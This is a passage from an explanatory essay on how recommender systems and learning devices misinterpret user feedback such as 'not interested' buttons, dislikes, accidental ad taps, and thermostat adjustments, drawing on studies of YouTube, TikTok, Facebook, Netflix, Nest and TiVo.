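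YouTube Shorts' "not interested" option can still be ambiguous now that the dislike button is gone. PPC Land quotes a viewer who complained that people were marking Shorts as "not interested" only because they used one of a few overused music tracks. YouTube now asks people why they chose that option, which would reveal when the music was the reason, if they answer. PPC Land's *YouTube Shorts removes dislike button, adds heart icon and 2x speed* notes that YouTube based the redesign on experiments but didn't disclose their scale or length.

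### Accidental taps on advertisements

A tap on a phone may be accidental. If someone's thumb lands on a shoe advertisement while she is scrolling through the news, the advertising system records a click, just as it does when she wants to buy the shoes.

There is no record of which taps were accidents, so researchers estimate this from how quickly people come back from the page they opened. In *You Must Have Clicked on this Ad by Mistake!* (2018), Tolomei, Lalmas and colleagues studied millions of ad clicks in Yahoo's mobile apps. For most ads, the time people spent on the advertiser's page fell into three overlapping clusters. The researchers interpreted these as accidental clicks, deliberate clicks that led to disappointment, and deliberate clicks that held the person's attention. The typical accidental visit lasted about 2.1 seconds. Yahoo kept the share of accidental clicks confidential.

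*Unbiased Filtering Of Accidental Clicks in Verizon Media Native Advertising* (Kaplan, Shtoff and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in a week of data, 4.17% of all clicks and 6.37% of smartphone clicks led to visits of less than three seconds. Verizon Media had recorded the visit length for only 13% of clicks and counted the rest as deliberate, so the true overall share of such short visits was probably higher.

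The researchers also compared two campaigns in the same position on the same site. One attracted 45.5% more clicks than the other overall, but only 6.1% more clicks of under three seconds. People therefore hit an advertisement by accident at nearly the same rate whether or not it attracted them, so accidental taps are random error rather than an inversion.

Apparently accidental clicks were more common among people who had seen few of the company's advertisements. They made up 6.37% of clicks from people who had seen at most ten in the past month, compared with 1.58% from people who had seen more than a thousand. A click from someone who has seen few of the ads is therefore slightly weaker evidence of interest than a click from someone who has seen many.

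When Tolomei and colleagues removed accidental clicks from the training data and tested the resulting model on live traffic, the click rate rose by 3.9% and revenue by 0.2%. According to Kaplan and colleagues, however, the company didn't adopt the method, because advertisers pay for accidental clicks too, and a model trained without them predicts too few clicks and loses auctions it should win.

Their own system uses a second, smaller model to estimate the chance of an accidental tap from the device, the advertisement's position on the page and how many advertisements the person has seen recently. The main model learns from deliberate clicks as before, but treats an accidental click like a skipped advertisement, to which it attaches only the small chance of a click estimated by the second model. In an 11-day live test, revenue rose by 1.18%. Revenue is an indirect measure of whether people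 saw advertisements that interested them, but the result suggests that the company had been learning something false from accidental clicks.

### Interpreting a signal separately for each user

Facebook's ranking counted everyone's hides equally, except superhiders', Oremus reported. Netflix likewise assumed that five stars meant the same thing from everyone. This assumption lets a company pool all its users' data, but a few people supply most of that data, so an average over all the presses of a button will mostly reflect what it means to the heaviest users. In a study of 52 million Facebook users, the most active 3% produced 52% of the likes, shares, reactions and comments, according to The Week's *How toxic superusers determine what everyone else sees on Facebook*.

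If superhiders made half of all hides, half of the hides in Facebook's data would be almost no evidence of dislike, and "hide" would look like a weak signal on average. A weight based on that average would overstate superhiders' dislike and understate that of someone who hides one post a year because it horrified her.

The alternative is to estimate what a signal means for each person. Facebook could measure how often a user hides posts she has liked. But most people leave too little data for a reliable estimate. If someone has liked 20 posts and hidden one of them by mistake, her measured rate is 5%, which could be fifty times the average.

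Statisticians often deal with this by blending each person's record with everyone else's. Say the average user hides 0.1% of the posts she has liked, and the system gives this average the weight of 100 liked posts. The woman who hid one of her 20 liked posts by mistake gets an estimate of (0.1 + 1) / (100 + 20), or about 0.9%, which is still close to an ordinary user's rate. A superhider who has liked 400 posts and hidden 380 of them gets (0.1 + 380) / (100 + 400), or about 76%, and the system has enough evidence to safely treat her differently.

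This works well for superhiders, who press the button constantly, but does little for someone who hides three posts a year for an unusual reason. Tolomei and colleagues ran into the same limit with apps. They estimated a separate time threshold for each app, but used a default for apps with too few clicks.

Habits also change. In the same study, the share of accidental clicks shifted after one app changed its interface. If a superhider gave up on clearing her feed and started hiding only posts that upset her, Facebook would keep discounting her hides even though they had become meaningful. A system that discarded old behaviour data sooner would adjust faster, but it would have less data about everyone.

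Grouping similar people is a simpler compromise. Verizon Media's model of accidental taps distinguishes newcomers from regulars and one kind of device from another, without learning each person's habits. This helps only if the groups use the button differently. Men and women had almost the same rate of accidental clicks, 4.85% and 5.09%, so separating them would have helped very little.

Facebook found another compromise for viewing time. It paid a panel of people, at one point about 1,000, to rate the posts in their feeds and explain their reactions. Facebook learned from their answers that a fixed number of seconds was a poor measure of interest, and that it was more useful to compare the time someone spent on a post with the time they spent on others in their feed, after allowing for slow internet connections. This adjusts for slow readers without having to model each one separately. Facebook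 product manager Max Eulenstein was aware that the comparison still doesn't distinguish fascination from horror.

Asking people what they meant can settle that, but a panel is better for finding common meanings than rare ones. A panel of 1,000 typical users would include only about 50 people from the 5% who did most of the hiding, and even fewer superhiders.

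## Requests for less that produced more or changed nothing

A person who presses "not interested" on a cooking video usually wants fewer cooking videos. If she sees more of them a week later, the platform may have reversed her request, or it may have ignored it while cooking videos became more common for everyone. The button may also have worked, if she would have seen even more without pressing it.

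A request for less is inverted only if it produces more. The best-known complaints about these buttons describe this happening, but in controlled tests, platforms mostly followed such requests weakly or not at all. Two widely used models do show how an inversion could happen.

### Models that can't record dislike

*Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008) described a way to recommend television shows from viewing records alone. These records don't reliably show dislike, because someone who never watched a show may hate it or may never have heard of it.

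For each user *u* and show *i*, the model starts from *r*, the number of times the user watched the show in full. Watching 70% of it once gives 0.7, and watching it twice gives 2. The model turns this number into a preference and a degree of confidence in that preference:

preference = 1 if *r* > 0, and 0 if *r* = 0

confidence = 1 + α*r*

Hu and colleagues got good results with α = 40. The model then describes each user by a list of numbers, *x*, and each show by a matching list, *v*. One number might capture how much comedy a show contains and how much the user likes comedy. The predicted preference is the product *x* · *v*, and the model looks for the lists that minimise

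Σ confidence × (preference − *x* · *v*)² + λ(Σ‖*x*‖² + Σ‖*v*‖²)

The first sum covers every pair of user and show, including shows the user never opened. The λ term keeps the numbers small so that the model doesn't overfit to chance events.

Suppose a viewer tries a crime drama, hates it and switches it off after a tenth of the running time. Her *r* is 0.1, so the model records a preference of 1 with a confidence of 5. A drama she never opened gets a preference of 0 with a confidence of 1. Watching a tenth of the first drama therefore counts five times as strongly in its favour as never opening the second counts against it.

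Suppose the model describes ten crime dramas identically, with a single number equal to 1, and we leave out the λ term. The viewer's predicted preference for crime drama is then the average of the ten preferences, weighted by confidence. It is 0 if she has opened none of them, and 5 / (5 + 9), or 0.36, after she gives up on one. If she gives up on all ten, it is 1, the same as for someone who watched all ten to the end.

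Hu and colleagues knew that viewing is an imperfect sign of liking, since viewers may fall asleep or leave the television on the same channel after another show. They suggest that a designer could require a minimum amount of viewing before setting the preference to 1. If the minimum were half an episode, the abandoned drama would have a preference of 0. With the same confidence formula, the drama would count against the genre with a confidence of 5, which is much closer to what the viewer meant.

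The basic model has no input for a "not interested" button, so a company that adds one has to handle it outside the model, for instance by removing the rejected show from the final list. Whatever the viewer watched before pressing the button still counts as a sign of interest.

### How a one-star rating can raise a predicted score

SVD++, which Koren also published in 2008, does use ratings, but it can still make this mistake. Koren and Bell, in *Advances in Collaborative Filtering*, explain how it works on the data from the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how subscribers would rate films. The predicted rating of film *i* by user *u* is

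*r̂* = μ + *b*ᵢ + *b*ᵤ + *q*ᵢ · (*p*ᵤ + |R(*u*)|^(−1/2) × Σ *y*ⱼ)

Here μ is the average of all ratings, *b*ᵢ is how far the film usually scores above or below that average, and *b*ᵤ is how generous the user is. The film's traits are in *q*ᵢ, and *p*ᵤ holds the user's tastes, learned from the stars she gave. R(*u*) is the set of films she has rated, and |R(*u*)| is the size of that set. The sum adds up *y*ⱼ for each film in the set, where *y*ⱼ is what the model infers about a person from the fact that she rated film *j* at all.

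This last part makes predictions more accurate because people choose what to rate. Someone who has rated five horror films is probably a horror fan, whatever ratings they gave. But the model learns *y*ⱼ from everyone who rated the film, and adds the same amount whether a user gave the film one star or five.

Suppose a woman has rated three films, none of them horror, and the model has no information about her taste in horror. The model uses a single trait, "horror", which equals 1 for two horror films of average quality. The matching *y* is also 1 for both horror films, and 0 for the three films she has already rated. She watches one of the horror films and gives it one star. The table shows the effect on her predicted rating for the other. The Netflix average of 3.6 is real, but the taste figures are invented.

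| Part of the prediction | Before she rates | Rating added, stars not yet learned | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ratings | 3.60 | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| From having rated a horror film | 0 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| From giving it one star | 0 | 0 | −0.43 at most |
| Predicted rating | 3.60 | 4.10 | 3.67 at least |

She has now rated four films, so the model multiplies the *y* of 1 by 1/√4, which adds half a star. Then it learns from the rating itself. It predicted 4.1 and she gave 1, an error of −3.1. On each pass through the data, it lowers her generosity and her taste for horror by the error times a step size. In Koren and Bell's settings, the step starts at 0.007 and shrinks by a tenth after every pass, so the steps add up to no more than 0.07, and each of the two numbers can fall by at most 0.22. The films' numbers hardly move, because they depend on thousands of other people's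 ratings.

The one-star rating has raised the prediction for a similar film. More such ratings would eventually lower it, because the boost grows roughly with the square root of the number of ratings, while the correction at first grows in proportion to that number.

A simple fix is to multiply each *y* by the rating minus the user's average, as in the version for explicit ratings listed on RecSysWiki, a reference site on recommender systems. In the example, the multiplier becomes (1 − 3.6)/√4, or −1.3, and the prediction drops to 2.3 before the model has learned anything else. It is unknown how often the original formula pushed real subscribers towards films they disliked, but its better overall accuracy suggests that it was right about most people.

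### Tests of YouTube's buttons

*Does This Button Work?*, by Firefox maker Mozilla, reports the largest independent test of such controls. It draws on data from 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. Volunteers pressed the button when they didn't want to see similar videos.

In Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, researchers randomly divided volunteers into groups. For four groups, the extension passed each button press on to YouTube as a "dislike", a "not interested", a "don't recommend channel" or a removal from the watch history, depending on the group. For a fifth, it sent nothing. People in all these five groups had asked for less, so the groups differed only in what the extension sent to YouTube.

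Research assistants then compared about 40,000 pairs of videos, each pairing a rejected video with one that YouTube recommended later, and a model trained on their judgements assessed the remaining pairs. When users sent YouTube no feedback, about 2.3% of recommendations were too similar to a video they had rejected. Every control lowered that figure. According to Engadget, the most effective control prevented 43% of the unwanted recommendations and the least effective prevented 11%.

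YouTube weakly followed the requests users made through the four controls Mozilla studied, but it didn't reverse them. TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want* claimed that at worst the tools made things worse, but Mozilla's results don't support that.

YouTube replied that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers, according to the Washington Examiner's *YouTube 'dislike' button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*. It also said that Mozilla had not taken into account how YouTube's systems work. YouTube's objection is fair for part of the study. Mozilla's volunteers were rejecting similar videos in general, but YouTube may apply each press of the button more narrowly. A volunteer who rejected footage of the war in Ukraine and then got more of it from another channel had a reasonable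 complaint, but YouTube may never have intended the button to block a subject.

"Don't recommend channel" has only one plausible meaning, so the objection doesn't apply to it. The button cut the rejected channel's share of recommendations from about 0.4% to 0.1%, when it should have cut it to zero. Mozilla couldn't rule out that some people had watched the channel again, but doubted that this explained every case.

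Tubefilter noted that the volunteers had chosen to take part and that Firefox competes with Google's Chrome. People who install an extension to complain about YouTube are probably not typical users, but random assignment still makes the comparison between the groups fair.

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, got quite different numbers from automated accounts. In August 2022 they ran 140 accounts, each assigned to one of four topics, such as the alt-right or the political left. Each account watched 40 videos on its topic, then repeated a single action 40 times to try to get rid of such videos. They counted how many of the first ten videos on the account's homepage were on the topic before and after.

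| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in topic's share of homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| "Dislike" | 12% | 45% for videos already watched, 30% for new recommendations |
| "Not interested" | 11% | 88% |

"Not interested" was the weakest control in Mozilla's test and the strongest in this one. The most likely reason is that the automated accounts pressed the button up to 40 times on a single topic and watched nothing in between, while Mozilla's volunteers used YouTube normally and may have gone on watching similar videos. Another difference is that Mozilla's measurements included the recommendations beside a playing video, where Liu and colleagues found that none of the actions had a significant effect.

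In a few of their results, the unwanted topic became more common. After accounts opened and disliked recommended videos from the political right, such videos rose from 26% to 34% of the homepage. An account has to open a video to dislike it, and YouTube may count that as interest, so a reversal is plausible. But with five accounts and ten recommendations each, the rise was from 13 videos to 17, which wasn't statistically significant. In accounts that only refreshed the page, the four topics' shares rose by an average of 32%, and those changes weren't significant either.

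The researchers also surveyed 300 American adults and estimated that 44% of adult YouTube users in the country didn't know "not interested" existed.

### Cloned accounts on TikTok

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a better way to show what would have happened without a request. They used a TikTok account to watch videos on one topic, recorded the data that the app sent to TikTok, and replayed it from new accounts. This gave them several accounts with the same viewing history, which they could then use in different ways at the same time.

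In a first test, the researchers cloned a TikTok account that had watched cooking videos and collected 400 videos for each kind of behaviour. Clones that kept watching cooking videos got 122 of them. Clones that skipped them got 64, and clones that marked them "not interested" got 19, about what an account with no history would get. The clones that used the button watched each cooking video before rejecting it, so TikTok received both a view and a rejection, and the rejection had more effect.

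The researchers then ran the experiment five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. Skipping and using the button both reduced how much of the topic accounts saw, and the button worked significantly better in 10 of the 15 runs. Next, some accounts went back to watching the topic while their twins kept rejecting it. The returning accounts saw significantly more of it than their twins in 11 of 15 runs if they had skipped, and in 5 of 15 if they had used the button.

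Kaplan and colleagues call this a "relapse" and worry about people who are trying to avoid harmful content. But TikTok was responding to new viewing and did not take "not interested" as a request for more. Its response would be right for someone who had changed her mind about cooking. Someone trying to stop betting has two conflicting wants, like the smoker who wishes to quit, and the response serves one of them.

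Automated accounts are also more consistent than people. A participant in the interview study *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) said that after she finished one long video, she had to mark related posts as "not interested" several times to undo its effect. The numbers may not hold up either, because *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that the results of such audits are hard to reproduce and soon go out of date.

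### "Not interested in Elon Musk"

In a test by Fortune magazine, one X account chose the option "not interested in Elon Musk", and the number of Musk's posts in its feed more than doubled (Hays, 2024, *Elon Musk's tweets about politics appear in X users' feeds*). The account was one of 12 new ones in the test, which ran for five days in October 2024, shortly before the American presidential election. None of the accounts followed Musk or engaged with his posts. Each had one five-minute session a day, and Fortune logged about 4,500 posts in all.

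But Musk's posts were becoming more common on nearly all the accounts. Eight of the 12 got none on the first day but got some every day after that. An account with interests in travel, careers and science went from two Musk posts in one session to 22 in a later one. So the doubling that Fortune saw after the request might have happened without it.

Two former Twitter employees gave Hays another explanation. One saw "no chance" that the feed was picking so many posts by one person naturally, and the other was almost certain that someone had manually overridden the ranking. The article also cites a report by The Verge that in 2023, after Musk complained about his falling views, X changed its code to let his posts bypass its usual filters. If X was boosting Musk for everyone, it ignored the account's request rather than misreading it. X did not respond to Fortune's questions.

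The test is good evidence that the option failed to keep Musk out of the feed. It provides almost no evidence that using the option made him appear more often, because only one account used it and Fortune had no identical account for comparison.

### Advertisements after a stillbirth

Gillian Brockell, a video editor at the Washington Post, was 32 weeks pregnant when her son died in November 2018. She came home from the hospital to social media feeds full of advertisements for maternity clothes. In an open letter to technology companies, which the NZ Herald reprinted, she described clicking "I don't want to see this ad" and saying it wasn't relevant to her. She then saw advertisements for nursing bras, strollers and DVDs about getting a baby to sleep. She concluded that the companies' software had inferred that she had given birth to a healthy child.

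If she was right, this is an especially cruel inversion. When a woman in late pregnancy stops finding maternity clothes relevant, it is usually because her baby has arrived. An advertising system could learn this from millions of users and be correct about most of them.

There is no reason to doubt what Brockell wanted, clicked or saw. She inferred that her clicks caused the change, and she put this more cautiously in an interview for BuzzFeed News' *This Mom Of A Stillborn Baby Is Calling On Tech Companies*, saying "it seemed what it learned was that I had delivered." Rob Goldman, then Facebook's vice-president of advertising, apologised and pointed her to a setting that blocks advertisements about parenting. He didn't address how the system had interpreted her answers in his published reply.

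The timing suggests another explanation. In a passage of her letter quoted in *How to stop pregnancy ads following you after a loss*, by Tommy's, Brockell guessed that Amazon had told Facebook her due date of 24 January, which was about six weeks after she published the letter. Parents usually buy strollers and nursing bras before the birth, so companies that knew the date could have started advertising them in the weeks before it, whatever she clicked. In that case they ignored her answers, but she couldn't have told the difference from her feed.

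She did find the parenting setting. The Mighty's *Woman's Open Letter After Her Son's Stillbirth Captures How Painful Social Media* (2018) reports that on 12 December she posted a picture of an adoption advertisement that had appeared in her feed afterwards. At the time, Facebook let people hide only three topics: alcohol, pets and parenting. It may not have classed adoption as parenting, in which case the advertisement reflected a gap in the filter, not a second reversal.

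### Training recommenders on negative feedback

Rejections are rare compared with views, so developers may be tempted to leave them out of training. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) analyses data from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou in which users watched an average of 7,417 videos each, but only about 29% gave negative feedback on even one.

*Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders* (Wang, Halpern and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google added rejections to the training of a recommender for a short-form platform with billions of users. Like X's feed, the recommender first gathers candidates and then ranks them. Google had trained the retrieval model, which gathers the candidates, only on positive actions and left dislikes to later stages.

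During training, a model tries to reduce a number called the loss. For an item the user liked, the loss was −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gives to recommending that item, so the model reduces its loss by raising *p*. For items the user disliked or skipped, the researchers added

−log(1 − *p*)

which the model reduces by lowering *p*. If *p* is 0.9 for a disliked item, the loss is 2.30, and if *p* is 0.2, it is only 0.22.

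Keeping the original formula and giving disliked items a negative weight would be simpler, but it would make training unstable. The slope of log(*p*) is 1/*p*, so for an item that the model already gives a one-in-a-million chance, the slope is a million. The slope of the new term at that point is about 1, so training has little further effect on the item.

To measure the effect of a dislike, Wang and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations in which a user went through 50 items. Two versions of the user watched the last item for the same long time, but only one then pressed "dislike". The researchers compared how many of the next recommendations came from the same creator or covered similar content. They also tried the models on real users.

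| How the retrieval model used dislikes | Similar content after a dislike (simulation) | Dislike rate on the homepage (real users) |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | No change | Baseline |
| As information about the user's past | −22.7% | −0.34%, not significant |
| As information and in the new loss | −60.8% | −2.44% |

The original model responded to the two users identically. It did not use the dislike but still counted the long view as interest, so it would treat someone who watched a video to the end and hated it as interested. A request for less can therefore lead to more if users watch the video before making the request. Later stages of the real system also respond to dislikes, which is one reason the gain was much smaller with real users than in the simulation.

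Repeated dislikes of the same creator fell by 9.6%, and the number of people dismissing recommendations fell by 2.05%, while the number of viewers fell by only 0.14%. The new loss didn't use dismissals, so the drop in dismissals is fairly good evidence that people saw less of what they didn't want. People might also press "dislike" less because they have given up on it.

Google also trained the model on skips, which are far more common than dislikes. Its measure of user enjoyment rose by 0.40%, and repeated skips of the same creator fell by 1.44%. *Learning and Optimization of Implicit Negative Feedback for Industrial Short-video Recommender System* (2023) reports a similar benefit on another video platform, where fewer users disliked a video or asked to see less like it.

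However, *Understanding and Modeling Passive-Negative Feedback for Short-video Sequential Recommendation* (2023) found that the videos people skip mostly belong to the same categories as the ones they like, and that treating every skip as a rejection works badly. Someone who loves cooking videos sees a lot of them and so skips a lot. A model that took each skip as a request for less cooking would infer the opposite of what she wants.

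Most of these experiments measure success by how often people complain, skip or keep watching. *CLEAR* (2026), which describes a system for steering Instagram's recommendations with written interests, includes a more direct test. The test randomly gives users either the existing filter for topics they have asked not to see or that filter plus a penalty for similar videos, then measures how many of the unwanted topics still appear.

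## False beliefs about the system, and behaviour meant to steer it

People often press "like" under a friend's photo just to please the friend. Someone who knows that the feed learns from likes may also press it to see more of the friend's posts, or hold back for fear of seeing too many. The log records the same kinds of action in both cases, but their meaning differs because the users have different ideas of how the system works.

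Some people don't know that the system learns from them, and others know but are wrong about how. People who understand how it learns, or think they do, may also behave strategically, acting partly to influence what the system shows them later.

### People who didn't know their feed was filtered

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. Twenty-five of them (62.5%) didn't know that Facebook filtered their News Feed. They believed that it showed every post from their friends, and that they missed posts because they scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

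The researchers then showed participants everything their friends had posted beside what Facebook had put in their feeds. Seven of those who hadn't known about the filter had assumed certain friends didn't post. Some had thought a friend was hiding posts from them because the two weren't close. The woman whose words became the paper's title had believed this about someone whose posts she never saw, and she later stopped using Facebook.

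Someone who expects Facebook to show her every post has no reason to press "like" just to keep a friend in her feed. She may read a schoolfriend's news with interest for years and never react to it. If Facebook treats her silence as a lack of interest, it will show her fewer of the friend's posts. She may then decide that the friend has gone quiet and stop looking at the friend's page, which gives Facebook even less reason to show her the posts.

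Eslami and colleagues didn't trace any friend's disappearance to this kind of silence, so the loop is only a plausible explanation. But they found that Facebook's choice of whose posts to show often differed from what people wanted. They grouped each participant's friends by whether Facebook showed their posts rarely, sometimes or mostly, and let the participant rearrange them. On average, participants moved 43% of their friends to another group. Participants were happier with the choice of individual posts, and would have switched only 17% between shown and hidden.

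Recommenders usually assume that people react only to the content in front of them, as Cen and colleagues explain. In one way, people who don't know about the filter fit this assumption. When they press "like" on a post, they probably do like it or its author, but their silence is harder to interpret.

Learning about the filter changed how people behaved. Of the 30 participants who answered a follow-up email two to six months later, 21 said they had started trying to influence their feeds, and ten of them had changed how they interacted with friends. Some had become choosier about what they liked. Others were liking more posts, including ones they had nothing to say about, so that they would keep seeing a friend's posts. Their likes now meant something different, but Facebook's logs would not have shown the change.

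### The 26-friends rumour

People can know that a filter exists without knowing how it works. In interviews with 40 users, Kirlik, Karahalios and colleagues found ten "folk theories" of Facebook's ranking (*First I 'like' it, then I hide it*, 2016).

Another such theory spread across Facebook. In December 2017, the fact-checking site Snopes began hearing about posts claiming that a new algorithm showed people posts from only a handful of their friends. By January, the claimed number was 25 or 26. The posts asked everyone who saw them to leave a comment, even just "hello" or a sticker, and copy the text to their own page. One version said a like wouldn't be enough.

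Facebook denied that any such limit existed, and Snopes called the posts "misguided and ineffective". But a year later, in *No, Your News Feed Is Not Limited to Posts From 26 Friends* (2019), Facebook admitted "a grain of truth" in the advice. Facebook hadn't blocked anyone, so a single comment wouldn't unblock them, but people who often exchanged comments with a friend were likely to see that friend's posts higher up. In January 2018, Facebook had also announced that it would favour posts likely to start conversations.

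Suppose a man copies the text to his page and 40 people comment. Some write "hello" because they miss him and want to see more of his posts, so their comments give Facebook the right signal. Others write it only to be polite, or comment to tell him that the rumour is false. If Facebook treats all 40 comments as interest in his posts, it is wrong about the people who would rather see less of him.

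A ranking that favours conversation also counts the comments in favour of the copied text and may show it to more people, who then add more comments. The ranking could therefore have helped to spread a false belief about how it works. Hardly anyone wants to read the text for its own sake, and one Snopes reader complained that friends were "littering" her feed with it.

Nobody has published a measurement of what these comments did to people's feeds. One "hello" probably had a small effect, and it would have been an inversion only for people who didn't want what they appeared to be asking for. Quartz reported that users felt they had lost control of their feeds and were looking for workarounds. Facebook already had a control called "See First", which puts a chosen person's posts at the top without having to guess what a comment means.

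### Turning up the thermostat

False beliefs can also make a signal too strong. In a typical heating system, the furnace runs at a single speed. The thermostat turns it on when the room is colder than the setting and off when the room reaches that temperature. A higher setting keeps the furnace running longer but doesn't heat the room any faster.

Many people believe that a house heats up faster if the thermostat is set higher. *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (Kempton, 1986) estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans held at least part of what it called the valve theory, in which the dial controls the flow of heat like a tap. Kempton had no national survey, but of the 12 people he interviewed most closely, two described the theory in full and at least three in part. In a Welsh study of 38 homes, 62% of residents said that a cold house would warm up sooner with the thermostat turned up full.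 Among 43 students in Massachusetts, between 24% and 46% said they would set the thermostat above the temperature they wanted, depending on which questions they had answered first.

One of Kempton's interviewees, Bill, compared the thermostat dial to a car's accelerator. If he came home cold, he might turn it up high for a while and then turn it down again. This does little harm on an ordinary thermostat if he remembers to turn it down, but a thermostat that learns from its users may store the high setting as the temperature he wants.

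The Nest, which went on sale in 2011, was the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. Google's *Change the temperature to update the thermostat schedule* explains that the thermostat's Auto-Schedule feature at first adds every adjustment to the schedule, but after about a week adds only patterns of at least two similar changes. The newest model instead uses Smart Schedule, which also learns from adjustments.

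Suppose a woman who holds the valve theory comes home at six to a house at 60°F (about 16°C). She wants it at 68°F, and her furnace can warm it by 4 degrees an hour, so the house will take two hours to reach 68 at any setting of 68 or above. She sets the thermostat to 80. At eight the house is comfortable, and she turns the dial down to 68.

If the thermostat stores both settings, it will switch to 80 at six the next evening and to 68 at eight. On an equally cold day, she won't notice anything wrong, because the house will again reach 68 just as the lower setting takes over. But if a mild day has left the house at 66, it will pass 68 at half past six and reach 74 by eight.

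On the first evening, the thermostat exaggerated her preference but didn't reverse it. She wanted the house 8 degrees warmer but set the thermostat 20 degrees above the current temperature. Whether the same mistake can cause an inversion depends on what the thermostat has already learned. The table assumes an invented rule that each adjustment moves the stored six o'clock setting halfway towards the new one.

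| Stored setting before | She wants | She sets | Stored setting after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 68 | 80 | 70 | 8 too low | 2 too high |
| 66 | 68 | 80 | 73 | 2 too low | 5 too high |
| 70 | 68 | 80 | 75 | 2 too high | 7 too high |

With a stored setting of 60 or 66, the adjustment moves the estimate in the right direction but too far, and from 66 it ends up further from what she wants than before. With a stored setting of 70, she would like the house slightly cooler than planned, but she arrives while the furnace is still warming it up, feels cold and turns the dial to 80 to heat it faster. The adjustment then moves the estimate in the wrong direction, which is an inversion.

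Waiting for two similar changes protects the schedule from a single odd evening but not from a habit. If she turns the dial to 80 whenever she comes home, her mistake becomes the kind of pattern the thermostat is designed to detect. The 68 she chooses later, and keeps for the rest of the evening, is a better guide to the temperature she wants.

She may also have a good reason for the high setting. Kempton points out that people who come in from the cold are still wearing cold clothes and sitting among cold walls, so they would be more comfortable if the air were warmer than usual for a while. She might really want 72 for the first half hour. The valve theory also works well enough that people have little reason to give it up. When questioned, Bill worked out that his parents' thermostat must switch itself on and off, but seven months later he told Kempton that he had forgotten the idea and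 had probably gone back to his old habits.

Kempton shows that many people hold the false belief, and other research shows that the Nest could store a setting its owner didn't mean to keep, but neither documents a Nest learning from someone who was trying to heat a house faster. Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people in 19 households with a Nest. One man had turned the temperature down while his pregnant daughter was visiting, because she disliked the heat. The Nest treated the change as part of his routine, although he wanted the house cooler only during her visit.

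Owners also changed their behaviour to suit what they thought the Nest was learning. One man played with his new thermostat all week and found that it had learned a "crazy" schedule. He erased the schedule and from then on adjusted the temperature no more than three times a day. Another owner was working at home when his Nest registered him as out and let the house heat up to about 80 degrees. He turned off the feature responsible, but still walked past the sensor once an hour for the next six hours to make sure it detected him.

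### TiVo owners who over-corrected

TiVo was a digital video recorder that also recorded programmes it predicted its owner would like. It learned from what people recorded and from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on the remote. In November 2002, a Wall Street Journal article, which vniow reposted as *what to do when your tivo thinks youre a pregnant gay man*, described owners who had tried to change TiVo's predictions.

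Basil Iwanyk, a film executive, noticed that his TiVo kept recording programmes with gay themes, which he hadn't asked for. He responded by recording war films and other "guy stuff", but he said he "overcompensated", and the TiVo started giving him documentaries about Joseph Goebbels and Adolf Eichmann.

Iwanyk made those recordings mainly to get less of something else, but TiVo counted them as requests for more of the same. It overestimated his interest in war films if he enjoyed them occasionally, or inferred an interest he didn't have if he recorded them only to change its recommendations. He couldn't see how much each recording counted, so he couldn't tell when he had recorded enough.

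The writer and actor Mike Binder had a similar problem after recording his own film, a comedy about a man whose wife becomes bisexual. He recorded the Playboy Channel and MTV's spring break coverage until the unwanted suggestions stopped. The recordings on the TiVo surprised his wife, and he explained that he was only "counterprogramming". By his account the recommendations had improved, but his viewing profile now contained interests he said he didn't have, because the software couldn't distinguish a recording made to mislead it from one made to watch.

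Another owner, Lukas Karlsson, gave a thumbs-down to every religious programme in the listings before TiVo could suggest any. TiVo then recorded films about grisly murders. He rejected those too, and ordered cooking shows to improve his profile. People also tried to steer shopping sites. After Ray Everett-Church bought a baby book for a pregnant friend, Amazon recommended parenting books for weeks, until he searched for enough books on politics and computers to displace them.

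These are individual reports, and the Journal had good reason to choose the funniest ones. Iwanyk's account fits a system that counts every recording as interest, but a channel might also have happened to show a lot of Nazi documentaries that month. Steering didn't always work. Dino Leon and his partner, who were gay and content with their TiVo's suggestions, tried for fun to confuse it with programmes like Jerry Springer's talk show, but it went on recording gay programmes.

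### The music-player experiment

For their experiment, Cen and colleagues built a music player with 196 popular songs from 16 genres and buttons to like, dislike, skip or restart each song. They analysed data from 657 of the 750 participants, excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very differently from everyone else.

Half the participants heard at the start that the player would learn their tastes and recommend songs to them at the end. The others heard that the study was about the musical tastes of the general population. Everyone then used the player for five minutes as they would use Spotify or Pandora.

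Before a second five-minute session, the researchers randomly gave each participant one of three descriptions of the algorithm. One said that it would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to how long people listened. The third didn't say how the algorithm learned. The player chose songs at random in both sessions, so the groups differed only in the description they received.

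| Comparison | Difference in likes and dislikes per session |
|---|---|
| Heard that likes matter, compared with no information | +2.9 |
| Heard that listening time matters, compared with no information | −3.0 |
| Expected recommendations, compared with not expecting them | +3.6 |

People told that likes mattered pressed "like" or "dislike" on an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those told that listening time mattered. The paper's abstract gives the ratio as 1.9, although these averages make it about 1.8. Listening time varied more from song to song among people told that it mattered, as it might if they were trying to emphasise their favourites, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

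Participants who expected recommendations also skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds and spent less time on each song. Cen and colleagues think these participants were moving through the songs quickly to give the algorithm more feedback. Because the researchers assigned people at random, the two groups should have had similar tastes on average. A recommender that treated every quick skip as dislike would wrongly conclude that the people expecting recommendations disliked more of the music.

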